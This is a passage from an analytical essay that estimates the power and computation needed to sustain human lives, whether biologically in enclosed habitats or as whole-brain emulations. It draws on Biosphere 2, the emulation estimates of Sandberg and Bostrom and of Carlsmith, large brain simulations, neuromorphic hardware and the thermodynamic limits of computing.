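The arrangements that use less power don't provide the same life. Giving up the Earth's 22 MW per person means giving up oceans, forests, weather and nearly all other species. Biosphere 2 enclosed a sample of them, with about 3,800 species in all. Cockroaches flourished there, but most of the vertebrate species and virtually all of the pollinating insects died out.

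People also lose space. Biosphere 2 had about 1,600 m² per crew member, and the crew still split into two factions that barely spoke to each other. The living quarters in BIOS-3 had roughly 10 m² per person with a full crew, including the kitchen, lavatory and workshop. Those crews stayed healthy and seem to have coped well, but the organizers had picked people who were good at avoiding conflict, and doctors watched them around the clock. The crews could also telephone the outside world and get out within 20 seconds if they had to. None of these experiments lasted longer than two years or involved raising a child, so we can learn little from them about how ordinary families would fare over a lifetime.

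Diets get narrower too. The BIOS-3 researchers hardly considered going without meat, on the grounds that "Siberians must have their meat!" People living on bacterial food, at 1.2 kW per person, would also give up bread, fruit and the work of growing them, unless their habitat used extra power to make something similar.

A supply of 100 W per person covers only the energy in their food. No real habitat could run on so little, because making food takes several times more energy than the food contains, even when bacteria produce it. People would also have no light, heating, medicine or way to talk to anyone at a distance. The average person today uses 2,250 W, which provides all of these, though people's shares are very unequal.

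The 20 W figure covers only the brain, while the whole body uses 100 W. A brain kept alive without a body would need machines to pump its blood, add oxygen and sugar, and remove waste, and those machines would use power too. An AI that wanted only living human bodies could keep people unconscious. *Synapses* notes that anaesthesia greatly reduces the brain's energy use, but switching the brain off completely would save at most 20 W.

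## How many operations per second a human mind needs

Published estimates of the computing a human mind needs vary much more widely than the upkeep of a living person, which ranges over six orders of magnitude depending on what you count. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists other people's estimates, from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second, and gives its own, from 10^15 to 10^43.

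Uncertainty about the number of synapses in a brain explains only a little of the spread in these figures, because most estimates fall between 10^13 and 10^15. The rest depends on how much a model keeps track of, how often it updates, and whether it has to copy a brain or only do what a brain does.

### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their report after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. They rank brain models by the finest level of detail each one tracks. Level 1 uses a few hundred modules that process information much as ordinary software would, level 2 tracks connections between brain regions, and level 11 tracks quantum effects inside molecules. They estimate the computing power needed for levels 3 to 10.

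| Level | Finest things the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4 | Individual spikes | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^7 |
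| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9 | Where in the cell those complexes sit | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others suspected that early emulations would need parts of level 8 or 9, though mature ones could run mostly at level 4 or 5. John Fiala, who proposed the ranking, thought level 4 was the coarsest that could capture an individual and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary.

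To get each total, Sandberg and Bostrom multiply the number of things to track by the operations each needs per time step and the number of steps per second. At level 4, 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each make 10^15 connections, each needing 10 operations per step at 1,000 steps per second. At level 5, the model divides neurons into 10^15 compartments, about one per synapse, each needing 1,000 operations per step at 10,000 steps per second. At level 6, it tracks 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments, again with 1,000 operations each per step and 10,000 steps per second.

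These products are rougher than the table suggests. The level 4 numbers multiply to 10^19, not the 10^18 in the table. The 1,000 operations at level 5 are supposed to cover a whole millisecond, or ten steps, which would make the total 10^21. Level 6 has ten times as many compartments as level 5 for no stated reason. Sandberg and Bostrom seem to have carried over level 5's 10^16 state variables (numbers the model must keep up to date) and called them compartments. Each slip changes a total by a factor of 10, and Sandberg and Bostrom describe the inputs as order-of-magnitude estimates that are "quite debatable".

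The level 6 total is probably far too high for a different reason. It is based on the computer updating every chemical concentration 10,000 times a second, but Sandberg and Bostrom point out that chemical processes in neurons take anywhere from less than a millisecond to weeks. If 99 percent of the concentrations needed only ten updates a second, the total would fall from 10^25 to about 10^23 FLOP/s, though the computer would need just as much memory.

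### One count in full

Zanichelli and colleagues work out two cases rather than a full range of levels. The simpler one, which they call a simplified lower bound, uses point neurons whose charge gradually leaks away. Each arriving spike causes a response that rises and fades along a fixed curve. The more complex one, the five-compartment model described earlier, uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how sodium and potassium flow through channels in the cell membrane. Its synapses weaken with heavy use and recover within seconds.

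A human mind could need more operations per second than even the complex case estimates. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. Neither case includes lasting memory, glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells) or neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons behave).

The complex case is the one that Binder prices in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* The count for its synapses is:

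*86 billion neurons × 2,000 synapses per neuron × 10,000 updates per second × 8 operations per update ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second*

The neurons themselves add 3 × 10^17 operations per second. The least certain number in the formula is the 8 operations per synapse update. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers have published much less on how much computation it takes to simulate synapses than neurons, even though synapses often account for most of the computation. If each update took 80 operations, the total would be 1.4 × 10^20 operations per second.

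Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 is also a compartmental model that tracks voltages and currents, with the same 10,000 steps a second, but it needs about 700 times as many operations per second. They assume six times as many synapses. They also assume 125 times as many operations for each synapse, because they give nearly every synapse its own compartment.

The computer can instead update a synapse only when a spike reaches it, a shortcut that Binder uses. This cuts the updates in the formula from 10,000 per second to between one and five, but raises the operations per update from 8 to about 100. The last row of the table also uses point neurons, at 5 operations per millisecond, and a simpler synapse that takes 10 operations per spike.

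| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five compartments, every synapse at every step | 3 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Five compartments, synapses on spikes, one per second | 3 × 10^17 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 3.1 × 10^17 |
| Five compartments, synapses on spikes, five per second | 3 × 10^17 | 8.5 × 10^16 | 3.8 × 10^17 |
| Point neurons, synapses on spikes, one per second | 4.3 × 10^14 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 2.1 × 10^15 |

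The total falls by a factor of more than 6,000 from the first row to the last, although the number of neurons and synapses stays the same. In the middle rows, the neurons account for most of the computing.

*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that a digital neuron and its synapses usually need 1 to 10 million operations a second. For 86 billion neurons, that is about 9 × 10^16 to 9 × 10^17 operations a second, which agrees with the middle rows.

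Sandberg and Bostrom expected this method to save much less. They used a formula from Brette, Rudolph and colleagues in which the computer updates each neuron at every step but processes a synapse only when a spike arrives. If a neuron has 10,000 synapses and each receives one spike per second, the neuron receives 10,000 spikes a second. Updating it at every spike takes as much work as updating it every tenth of a millisecond, so waiting for spikes saves nothing. Binder's large saving is possible because the program he starts from also updates every idle synapse. An "event-driven" program can therefore save a factor of several hundred or nothing, depending on what the earlier program was doing.

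The number of operations needed also depends on the type of chip. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* accepts that about 10^14 spikes cross the brain's synapses each second, but argues that a graphics chip would need more like 10^17 FLOP/s to process them. To use the chip's fastest circuits, a program would have to represent the brain's sparse connections as a dense grid, and the chip would also multiply all the zeros that stand for missing connections.

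### Why memory runs out first

The ratio of operations per second to bytes of memory, calculated for both a program and a chip, shows whether processing speed or memory determines how many chips the program needs. The complex case with every synapse updated at every step needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and 2.7 petabytes, or about 5,000 operations per second for each byte. An H100 offers about 840, so processing speed is the limit. If the program updates synapses only on spikes, it needs about 115 operations per second per byte, and memory becomes the limit. A set of H100s with enough memory then has about seven times as much processing speed as the program can use.

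The point-neuron model in the last row of the table would fill 0.7 petabytes even if it stored just one 4-byte number per synapse, and it would need only about 3 operations per second for each byte. The more unnecessary arithmetic a program skips, the more its cost depends on memory.

Supercomputers' speed has grown much faster than their memory. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, an American supercomputer of the 2020s. El Capitan performs about 42,400 times as many operations per second but has only 540 times as much memory. Operations per second for each byte of memory rose from about 4 to about 320, so the older machine's ratio of speed to memory was better suited to running a brain of point neurons.

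Data movement has also fallen behind arithmetic. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between machines by 1.4. Over 20 years, those rates make arithmetic 59,000 times faster, memory 110 times faster and links 29 times faster. In a 2020 analysis cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, Cremonesi and colleagues found that memory speed and delays between machines were the main bottlenecks for every type of neuron model they tested.

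Programmers can sometimes reduce the memory a program needs by having it do more arithmetic. In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich ran a network with 10^15 synapses on 27 processors by regenerating its connections whenever he needed them instead of storing them. He could do this only because a formula had generated the connections. A particular person's wiring reflects a lifetime of experience, so an emulation of that person has to store it.

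### Matching what a brain can do

The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s that people often quote for the human brain comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. This is a different question from how much computing an emulated human would need.

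The mechanistic method is to estimate how much computation it would take to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough. The point-neuron count above falls within this range, and the five-compartment counts are all above it.

The functional method estimates the computing power needed for a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, then scales that up to the whole brain. Moravec used the retina to get 10^14 operations per second, and Sandberg and Bostrom list an estimate by Ralph Merkle of 10^12 to 10^14. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain and nobody is sure of everything the visual cortex does. Newer models of retinal neurons based on deep neural networks also suggest higher numbers than the old ones.

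The limit method starts from the brain's power use of 20 W. Erasing one bit must release about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most about that many operations a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain's performance takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

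Sandberg and Bostrom's level 6 total, 10^25, is more than 1,000 times higher than this limit. The two figures are compatible because the limit applies only to the brain's own computing, while a level 6 emulation must also calculate physical changes that simply happen in a brain, such as a molecule drifting across a synapse.

Carlsmith's communication method uses the amount of information that passes between parts of the brain as evidence of how much the brain computes. He hasn't checked estimates of this kind and discusses them only briefly. Robert Freitas's figure of 10^14 bits a second, from Sandberg and Bostrom's list, gives an idea of the scale. Freitas assumed 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing ten times a second.

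Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. He warns that he isn't a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the way he found his experts may have favoured people who expect low numbers. Less might also be enough, because it is easier to show that a given amount of computing is sufficient than to rule out smaller amounts.

Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations per second is for matching human abilities, not for reproducing a particular person. In the shorter summary on Open Philanthropy's site, he says that the systems he has in mind don't need to resemble the brain's internal dynamics. A machine could meet his standard by writing, planning and recognizing faces as well as people do, without being a copy of anyone or thinking the way humans think. An AI whose preference covers anything as capable as a human may need less computation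 than this. The figure is almost no help in estimating how much it would need if it wants a particular person.

Limited evidence suggests that the information distinguishing one person's mind from another's might be small. The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist behind the Landauer limit) concluded from memory experiments that people learn about 2 bits a second while awake, or roughly 1.5 × 10^9 bits (190 megabytes) over a lifetime. Binder puts the information in a brain's wiring at 1.7 × 10^16 bits, about ten million times as much. If Landauer's figure covered everything that makes a person who they are, a cheap general-purpose mind could become that person by loading a small file. But his experiments measured only what people could remember, and skills, habits and temperament may take up much more of the wiring than memories do.

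Simulating a body and its surroundings adds noticeably to the total only if the mind itself needs relatively little computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 10^14 FLOP/s for a detailed body and several times that for surroundings that would convince all the senses. Together they would add a few thousandths of a percent to the 1.4 × 10^19 count, but perhaps 50% to a mind that ran on 10^15 FLOP/s.

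### Which details matter

Any emulation above the level of atoms relies on brains having what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a model can leave out everything below some level and still behave correctly. Engineers can predict what a computer chip will do from its ones and zeros, for example, without tracking the electrons, because small disturbances in the current don't change the bits. A brain emulation that left out the lower levels would not behave correctly if brains are instead like turbulent fluids, in which small swirls keep altering the large ones.

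Brains are sensitive to small events. In work by Houweling and Brecht that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, stimulating a single neuron could influence a decision about a sensation. That is a good reason to model individual neurons, though it doesn't show that single molecules matter. Brains are also noisy, so the same person in the same situation could do slightly different things. An emulation whose errors were smaller than that noise would come to behave differently from the original, but only in ways the original might have behaved anyway.

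The evidence on single neurons mostly favours simple models. Izhikevich (2004) compared eleven models by how many features of real neurons they could reproduce, such as firing in bursts. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations reproduced 19 features at 1,200 operations per millisecond. Izhikevich's own model reproduced 21 at only 13 operations per millisecond, and the simplest point neuron reproduced 3 at 5. But Zanichelli and colleagues report later work by Skocik and Long showing that Izhikevich's model behaves differently when the time step changes, and that running it accurately can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond, which removes most of its advantage.

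Izhikevich's comparison also leaves out dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its signals. A branch can do more than add up its inputs, so one neuron can act like a small network. According to a review by Herz, Gollisch and colleagues, models with a few compartments can do most of the computing that neurons are known to do, except for some processing in dendrites. If that processing mattered and each neuron needed 500 compartments instead of 5, the neurons alone would take 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, more than double the full count above.

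Simulating neuromodulators would probably take less computation. They spread through the fluid between cells, so a model could divide the brain into small cubes and track the concentrations in each one. A brain of 1.4 litres holds 1.4 × 10^12 cubes 10 micrometres wide, not the 1.4 × 10^18 that Sandberg and Bostrom give. That is about a hundredth of the number of synapses. Tracking 100 chemicals in each cube, with 10 operations per chemical and 100 updates a second, would take 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, less than half of what the five-compartment neurons need.

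Nobody knows how much glia contribute to thought. The brain has roughly as many glial cells as neurons, so if each one took as much computing as a five-compartment neuron, they would add 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That would nearly double the total for a program that updates synapses only on spikes but hardly change the 1.4 × 10^19 count.

Lasting changes in synapses, which an emulation needs to form memories, could require more operations. Biologists have identified about 200 chemicals involved in strengthening and weakening synapses, but many of them may be backups for a few basic functions. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very likely that a handful of state variables per synapse would cover most of what researchers observe, but they leave open whether a model has to include the full chain of reactions.

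Including a good part of that chain would take a manageable number of extra operations. Some existing models track about 30 substances. If a simulation tracked 30 at every synapse, with 10 operations for each and ten updates a second, it would need an extra 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 4 bytes per substance, it would also need 20 more petabytes of memory, over seven times what the complex case uses. The effects of drugs on memory, described earlier, suggest that some of this chemistry matters. But because learning takes seconds to days, simulating the chemistry would increase the computer memory needed much more than the arithmetic.

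A separate problem is how much of this detail a scan can recover. Zanichelli and colleagues highlight a study by Holler and colleagues, who found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one region of the mouse cortex. A model could then use a measurement of size in place of much of the chemistry. But Sandberg and Bostrom note that some synapses are silent because they lack a particular receptor, yet look the same as active ones under an electron microscope.

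### Evidence from worms and flies

The best test of how much detail is enough would be a small animal whose wiring biologists already know. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a map of their connections has existed since 1986. The OpenWorm project combined that wiring with models of ion channels and of the worm's body, and a newer model, BAAIWorm, simulates a worm that senses its surroundings and crawls in response. Schons says the resulting behaviour is still limited and often inaccurate. Binder reported in 2026 that BAAIWorm can't learn, because its connections are fixed, and that it doesn't represent any individual worm.

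A shortage of computing can't explain the simulated worm's poor performance. At Schons's 10 million operations per neuron, a worm would need 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s, and one H100 could supply 20,000 times that. The modellers lack measurements, because many different settings of the neurons and connections can produce the same recorded activity. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that models trained purely on recordings would need almost ten times as many recordings as now exist to predict the worm's neurons well. The simulated worm's poor performance is therefore weak evidence that brains need finer models, since a detailed model with the wrong settings will fail too.

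Fruit flies provide better evidence for coarse models. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's wiring diagram to build a model of more than 127,000 neurons, and successfully tested it against the circuits real flies use for feeding and grooming. Like other current models of whole brains, it uses simple neurons. If a model built from wiring and simple neurons can predict which cells respond to the taste of food, much of the finer detail may not matter for that prediction.

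But predicting what a few circuits do is much easier than reproducing a whole fly. Flies court, fight, learn and differ in temperament. Researchers have built a detailed virtual fly body, NeuroMechFly, which can walk, groom and fly, but separate control programs move it because nobody has yet connected it to a model of the brain. As of 2026, Binder still considers emulating the whole animal out of reach.

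Sandberg and Bostrom propose finding out which details matter by running a model at the finest level possible, then simplifying it step by step until its behaviour changes. They expect early emulations to need more detail than later ones, because nobody will know at first what they can safely leave out. An AI could start with mice, which have about a thousandth as many synapses as people. Even at level 6, an emulated mouse would take about 10^22 FLOP/s, and the AI would need to run it only until it knew what to remove.

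## How much energy the computing takes, now and at the physical limit

Computers rarely run brain models at near full speed, so a count of operations doesn't show how much energy a model uses. The largest simulations that people have run provide a check. Two have as many neurons as a human brain. A third covers only a mouse's cortex, with about a ten-thousandth as many neurons, but models each neuron in far more detail.

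### Two networks with 86 billion neurons

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai built the first human-sized network, the Digital Twin Brain. It has 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, updates every millisecond, and ran on 14,012 graphics chips. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that one second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The figure of about 1/120 of natural speed mentioned earlier is the slower of these results.

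If each chip drew 300 W, which is typical for chips of that kind, the chips together drew 4.2 MW and used between 270 million and 500 million joules per simulated second. A living brain uses 20 joules per second.

Software accounts for some of the difference. Lu and colleagues list two earlier simulations on Japan's K computer, which drew about 12.7 MW at full load. In one, simulating one second of activity in 1.86 billion neurons took 2,482 seconds on 82,944 of the machine's 88,128 nodes (its separate computers). In the other, simulating one second of activity in 6.04 billion neurons took 322 seconds on 63,504 nodes. On the same hardware, the energy per neuron for each simulated second fell from about 16 joules to about half a joule. The Digital Twin Brain uses about 0.003 joules, partly because it takes longer time steps and has fewer synapses per neuron.

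The second human-sized network, CerebroSim, has 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran it on 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. LineShine is the world's fastest computer and draws 42.2 MW, according to TOP500 (2026), so CerebroSim's share of the nodes would draw about 34 MW. The processors account for 25 MW of that, at 690 W each (ServerNews, *Два кристалла, 304 ядра и 32 Гбайт HBM*).

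Feng and colleagues don't state how much brain time their run covered, so we can't calculate its real-time factor from their results. The main computation took about 2,900 seconds at 34 MW, which comes to 10^11 joules, enough to run a living brain for 160 years. The run would need to have covered about six minutes of brain activity to match the Digital Twin Brain's best energy per simulated second.

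Both machines spent little of their energy on arithmetic that the model needed. CerebroSim performed 24 million billion operations per second, or about 0.7 billion per joule. LineShine reaches 52 billion per joule on Linpack, the standard supercomputer benchmark, which solves a huge set of equations. On the Digital Twin Brain's chips, even the fastest stage reached only 0.15 trillion operations per second, against a theoretical peak of about 9 trillion. Lu and colleagues attribute this shortfall to memory and communication. Feng and colleagues describe a communication problem in CerebroSim, whose messages between processors average 357 bytes. The network works efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending each message separately would use only about 4 percent of its capacity.

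Neither network is a copy of anyone's mind. Both start from MRI scans, which show how strongly brain regions connect but not which neurons connect. The Digital Twin Brain divides the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide. An average cube of cortex contains more than 800,000 neurons, and the program connects them at random within limits set by the scans and other anatomical data. CerebroSim can recreate a neuron's connections from random numbers whenever the neuron fires, which cut memory use by 78 percent in one test. Izhikevich used the same method in 2005, but it wouldn't work for a particular person's wiring.

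Lu and colleagues tuned their network to brain scans of a person doing a visual task, and report a correlation above 0.65 between the simulated and real signals. But those signals reflect blood flow in cubes of brain tissue, each containing many neurons. Comparing the network with the brain neuron by neuron would require recordings that don't exist. Zanichelli and colleagues say no method has yet captured individual spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

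### A mouse cortex in detail

The mouse simulation ran on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain* describes neurons shaped like trees, with ions flowing and voltages changing in many compartments along the branches. The model has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, and it used 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes. Liarokapis's *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) gives a real-time factor of about 32, meaning that each simulated second took about 32 seconds to compute.

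All of Fugaku draws about 30 MW on Linpack, so this share of it would draw about 27 MW. At that power, each simulated second took 880 million joules, or 97 joules per neuron, about 30,000 times as much as in the Digital Twin Brain. Simulating 86 billion neurons this way in real time would take 8.4 × 10^12 W, nearly half the power humanity uses.

The run also gives an independent check on the operation counts in the last section. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10^15 operations per second. Multiplying that by 32 seconds and dividing by 9 million neurons gives 26 billion operations per neuron for each simulated second. A human brain at the same rate would need 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about 160 times the count for five-compartment neurons and a fifth of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for level 5. This figure probably overstates what a human brain would need at this level of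 detail, because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few connections, and it includes any arithmetic that better software could avoid.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Estimated power | Real-time factor | Joules per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 graphics chips | 4.2 MW | 65 to 119 | 2.7 to 5.0 × 10^8 |
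| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | 18,432 LineShine nodes | 34 MW | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | 27 MW | 32 | 8.8 × 10^8 |

### Brain-inspired chips

Ordinary computers keep memory and processor apart and use much of their energy moving data between them. Neuromorphic chips such as TrueNorth avoid much of this movement by putting small memories beside small processors.

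Intel announced Hala Point, a neuromorphic machine about the size of a microwave oven, in April 2024. It has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and Intel gives its maximum power as 2,600 W. Seventy-five of these machines would draw 195 kW and hold the brain's 86 billion neurons, but only about 10 trillion of its 170 trillion synapses. Holding all the synapses would take about 1,330 machines drawing 3.5 MW, still 35,000 times what a living body uses.

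Per synapse, this is about 280 times less energy than the Digital Twin Brain used for each simulated second. Intel says Hala Point can run its full number of neurons 20 times faster than a brain. If it could do this with a brain-like network and no extra power, the advantage would grow to about 5,600 times, within a factor of two of the 10,000-fold improvement suggested earlier for neuromorphic computers. A second of simulated life would then take about 170,000 joules, compared with 100 for a body. Nobody has linked 1,330 of these machines, and this calculation doesn't include the energy needed to send spikes between them.

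Each SpiNNaker2 chip has 152 small general-purpose processors that use less power when their workload is light. Engineers in Dresden and Manchester designed it to succeed SpiNNaker, a machine with a million processors that draws up to 100 kW and was designed to simulate a billion simple neurons. They planned a SpiNNaker2 machine with ten million processors and more than 50 times SpiNNaker's capacity. If it could simulate 50 billion neurons on the same 100 kW, a network of 86 billion would take about 170 kW. The 50-fold increase is a design goal, though, and the 100 kW is an assumption.

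Measurements on the original SpiNNaker are less encouraging. In 2020 Oliver Rhodes and colleagues used it to simulate a square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses, at natural speed. It used about 6 × 10^-7 joules each time a spike reached a synapse. The Digital Twin Brain, at the power assumed here, used about 8 × 10^-7 joules. A living brain with 170 trillion synapses, each receiving one spike a second, uses about 1.2 × 10^-13 joules per arrival, even if all 20 W of its power is attributed to the synapses. SpiNNaker's chips use an old manufacturing process, so newer ones should do much better, but to match the brain they would have to use about five million times less energy per arrival than SpiNNaker did.

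### How fast computers are improving

The most energy-efficient supercomputer, KAIROS in Toulouse, performs 73.3 billion operations per joule, according to TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026). An IBM Blue Gene/P led the first Green500 list, in November 2007, with 0.36 billion. The record has grown about 200-fold since then, doubling about every 2.4 years.

The energy efficiency of the best supercomputers has hardly improved lately. A German machine called JEDI reached 72.7 billion operations per joule in May 2024, within 1 percent of today's leader, KAIROS. Three of the top ten machines still use the H100 chip from 2022, and all three are within 9 percent of KAIROS. Linpack, the benchmark used to rank these machines, requires very precise arithmetic, while chipmakers have concentrated on the less precise arithmetic that AI uses. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that leading chips'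 efficiency at this less precise arithmetic improves by about 40 percent a year, doubling roughly every two years.

An emulation may not benefit much from either kind of progress. TOP500 also runs a benchmark called HPCG, which moves a lot of data for each operation, as brain models do. If LineShine draws the same power on every test, it performs 188 billion operations per joule with less precise arithmetic, 52 billion on Linpack and 0.5 billion on HPCG. CerebroSim's 0.7 billion is close to the HPCG figure. Fugaku, which entered the list six years before LineShine, in 2020, also performs about 0.5 billion operations per joule on HPCG, so LineShine is no more efficient on that benchmark.

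Cutting the emulation's power use from 14 MW to a body's 100 W would require a 140,000-fold improvement in energy efficiency, or about 17 doublings. That would take 41 years if efficiency doubled every 2.4 years and 34 years if it doubled every two. Reaching the 10,000 W allowed for a person in a habitat would require between 10 and 11 doublings, or about 25 years at the slower rate. The energy efficiency of storing and moving data would have to improve as much as that of arithmetic.

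An AI that could wait that long, or design better hardware sooner, would be limited mainly by the laws of physics.

### The Landauer limit

A box containing one molecule of gas can store a bit, which is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it's in the right half. To erase the bit, you have to put the molecule in the left half without knowing where it started. You can do this by pushing a piston in from the right to the middle of the box.

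The molecule bounces off the piston and resists it. One molecule at temperature *T* in a volume *V* exerts an average pressure of *kT* ÷ *V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree. The work of pushing slowly is this pressure added up over the whole change in volume:

*work = ∫ (kT ÷ V) dV, from half the box to the full box = kT ln 2*

The molecule ends at the same temperature, so it has the same energy as before, and all of the work has left the box as heat. At 300 degrees above absolute zero, roughly room temperature, that heat is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

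A better device can't go below this limit. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the memory by *k* ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy by absorbing at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the limit in 2012 by using lasers to move a tiny glass bead between two positions. The more slowly they erased the bead's position, the closer the heat came to the limit.

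To apply the limit to an emulation, we need to know how many bits each operation erases. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers gives one 32-bit result, so a computer that discards the inputs loses about 32 bits. The calculations below assume 100 erasures per operation, to allow for other erasures besides these. Each operation then releases at least 2.9 × 10^-19 joules. An H100 uses 36 million times as much, so its efficiency would have to double about 25 times to reach this limit.

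Ordinary circuits erase far more than 100 bits per operation. A multiplier contains thousands of logic gates, and most of them discard information each time they operate. For example, if an AND gate outputs 0, its inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. A pessimistic assumption for ordinary logic is 10,000 erasures per operation.

Ordinary logic also must use more than the minimum energy for each erasure, because heat can knock a switch into the wrong position. The chance of that falls exponentially with the energy that holds the switch in place. An error rate of one in 10^20 takes about 46 *kT*, or 66 times the Landauer limit, and ordinary circuits turn that energy into heat every time they switch. With 10,000 erasures at 66 times the minimum, an operation takes 1.9 × 10^-15 joules. That is 5,500 times less than an H100 uses, or about 12 doublings of efficiency. Both inputs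 are rough, but they suggest that ordinary logic could stop improving before it reached the 17 doublings that the 14 MW emulation needs.

### Reversible computers

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle use almost no energy. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed how to do any calculation this way. The computer records every intermediate result, copies the final answer elsewhere, then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the record to blank without erasing it. The method roughly doubles the number of operations and needs enough memory to hold the record.

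The memory an emulation needs depends on how often the computer runs backwards. The five-compartment model that updates every synapse at every step holds 2.7 petabytes of data and runs at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 1.4 × 10^15 operations per time step of 0.1 milliseconds. Recording 32 bits for each operation would take 5.6 petabytes per step. Running backwards after each step clears that record but leaves both the old and new states of the brain, and the computer has to erase the old one to make room for the next. Erasing 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times a second takes at least 0.6 W, compared with 4 W if the computer erased 100 bits per operation.

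The computer could instead run forward for a second before running backward. Erasing one old state per second would take 0.06 milliwatts, but the record would grow to 56,000 petabytes. Bennett later showed how to reduce the memory needed by saving occasional checkpoints and repeating parts of the calculation, which takes more time.

Reversible circuits also have something like friction. Moving charge around a circuit quickly wastes energy, and in a well-designed reversible circuit the waste per operation is roughly proportional to speed. Running each circuit at a tenth of the speed makes each operation waste a tenth as much. An AI that still wanted its emulations to live at natural speed would need ten times as many circuits. In symbols, if *R* is the total number of operations per second, *N* is the number of circuits and *c* is a constant that depends on the technology:

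*power wasted = c × R² ÷ N*

Ten times the equipment therefore cuts the waste to a tenth. The saving has a limit, because real circuits leak a little energy even when idle, and a larger machine leaks more. At some size, adding circuits increases the leakage by more than it reduces the friction. Hanson expects emulations to use much less energy than brains, but that depends on machines of this kind. So far, engineers have built only small test circuits.

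### Cold computers

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 3 degrees above absolute zero could in principle erase bits with a hundredth of the energy it would need at 300 degrees. On Earth, the energy needed for refrigeration cancels this saving. A refrigerator that moves heat from 3 degrees to 300 must use at least 99 joules of work for each joule it removes, which brings the total back to the energy needed to erase the bit at 300 degrees. Real refrigerators need several times more work than that. Cooling can still be worthwhile for hardware that uses far more energy than the limit, such as superconducting circuits, which carry current without resistance.

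In deep space, a computer can shed heat without a refrigerator by radiating it away. The machine would have to be slightly warmer than empty space, which is at 2.7 kelvin, and cold surfaces radiate very slowly because the energy they give off each second is proportional to the fourth power of their temperature.

Suppose an emulation needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and erases 100 bits per operation. At 300 K it releases 4 W, which a radiator smaller than a playing-card box could handle. At 30 K it releases 0.4 W and needs about 9 square metres of radiator. At 3 K it releases only 0.04 W but needs about 25,000 square metres, because radiation arriving from space cancels most of what the radiator gives off. The radiator would also have to stay shaded or far from the Sun, and the emulation would still need a power source. For an AI with plenty of sunlight, saving about 4 W may not justify building a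 radiator that large.

### The gap at each level of detail

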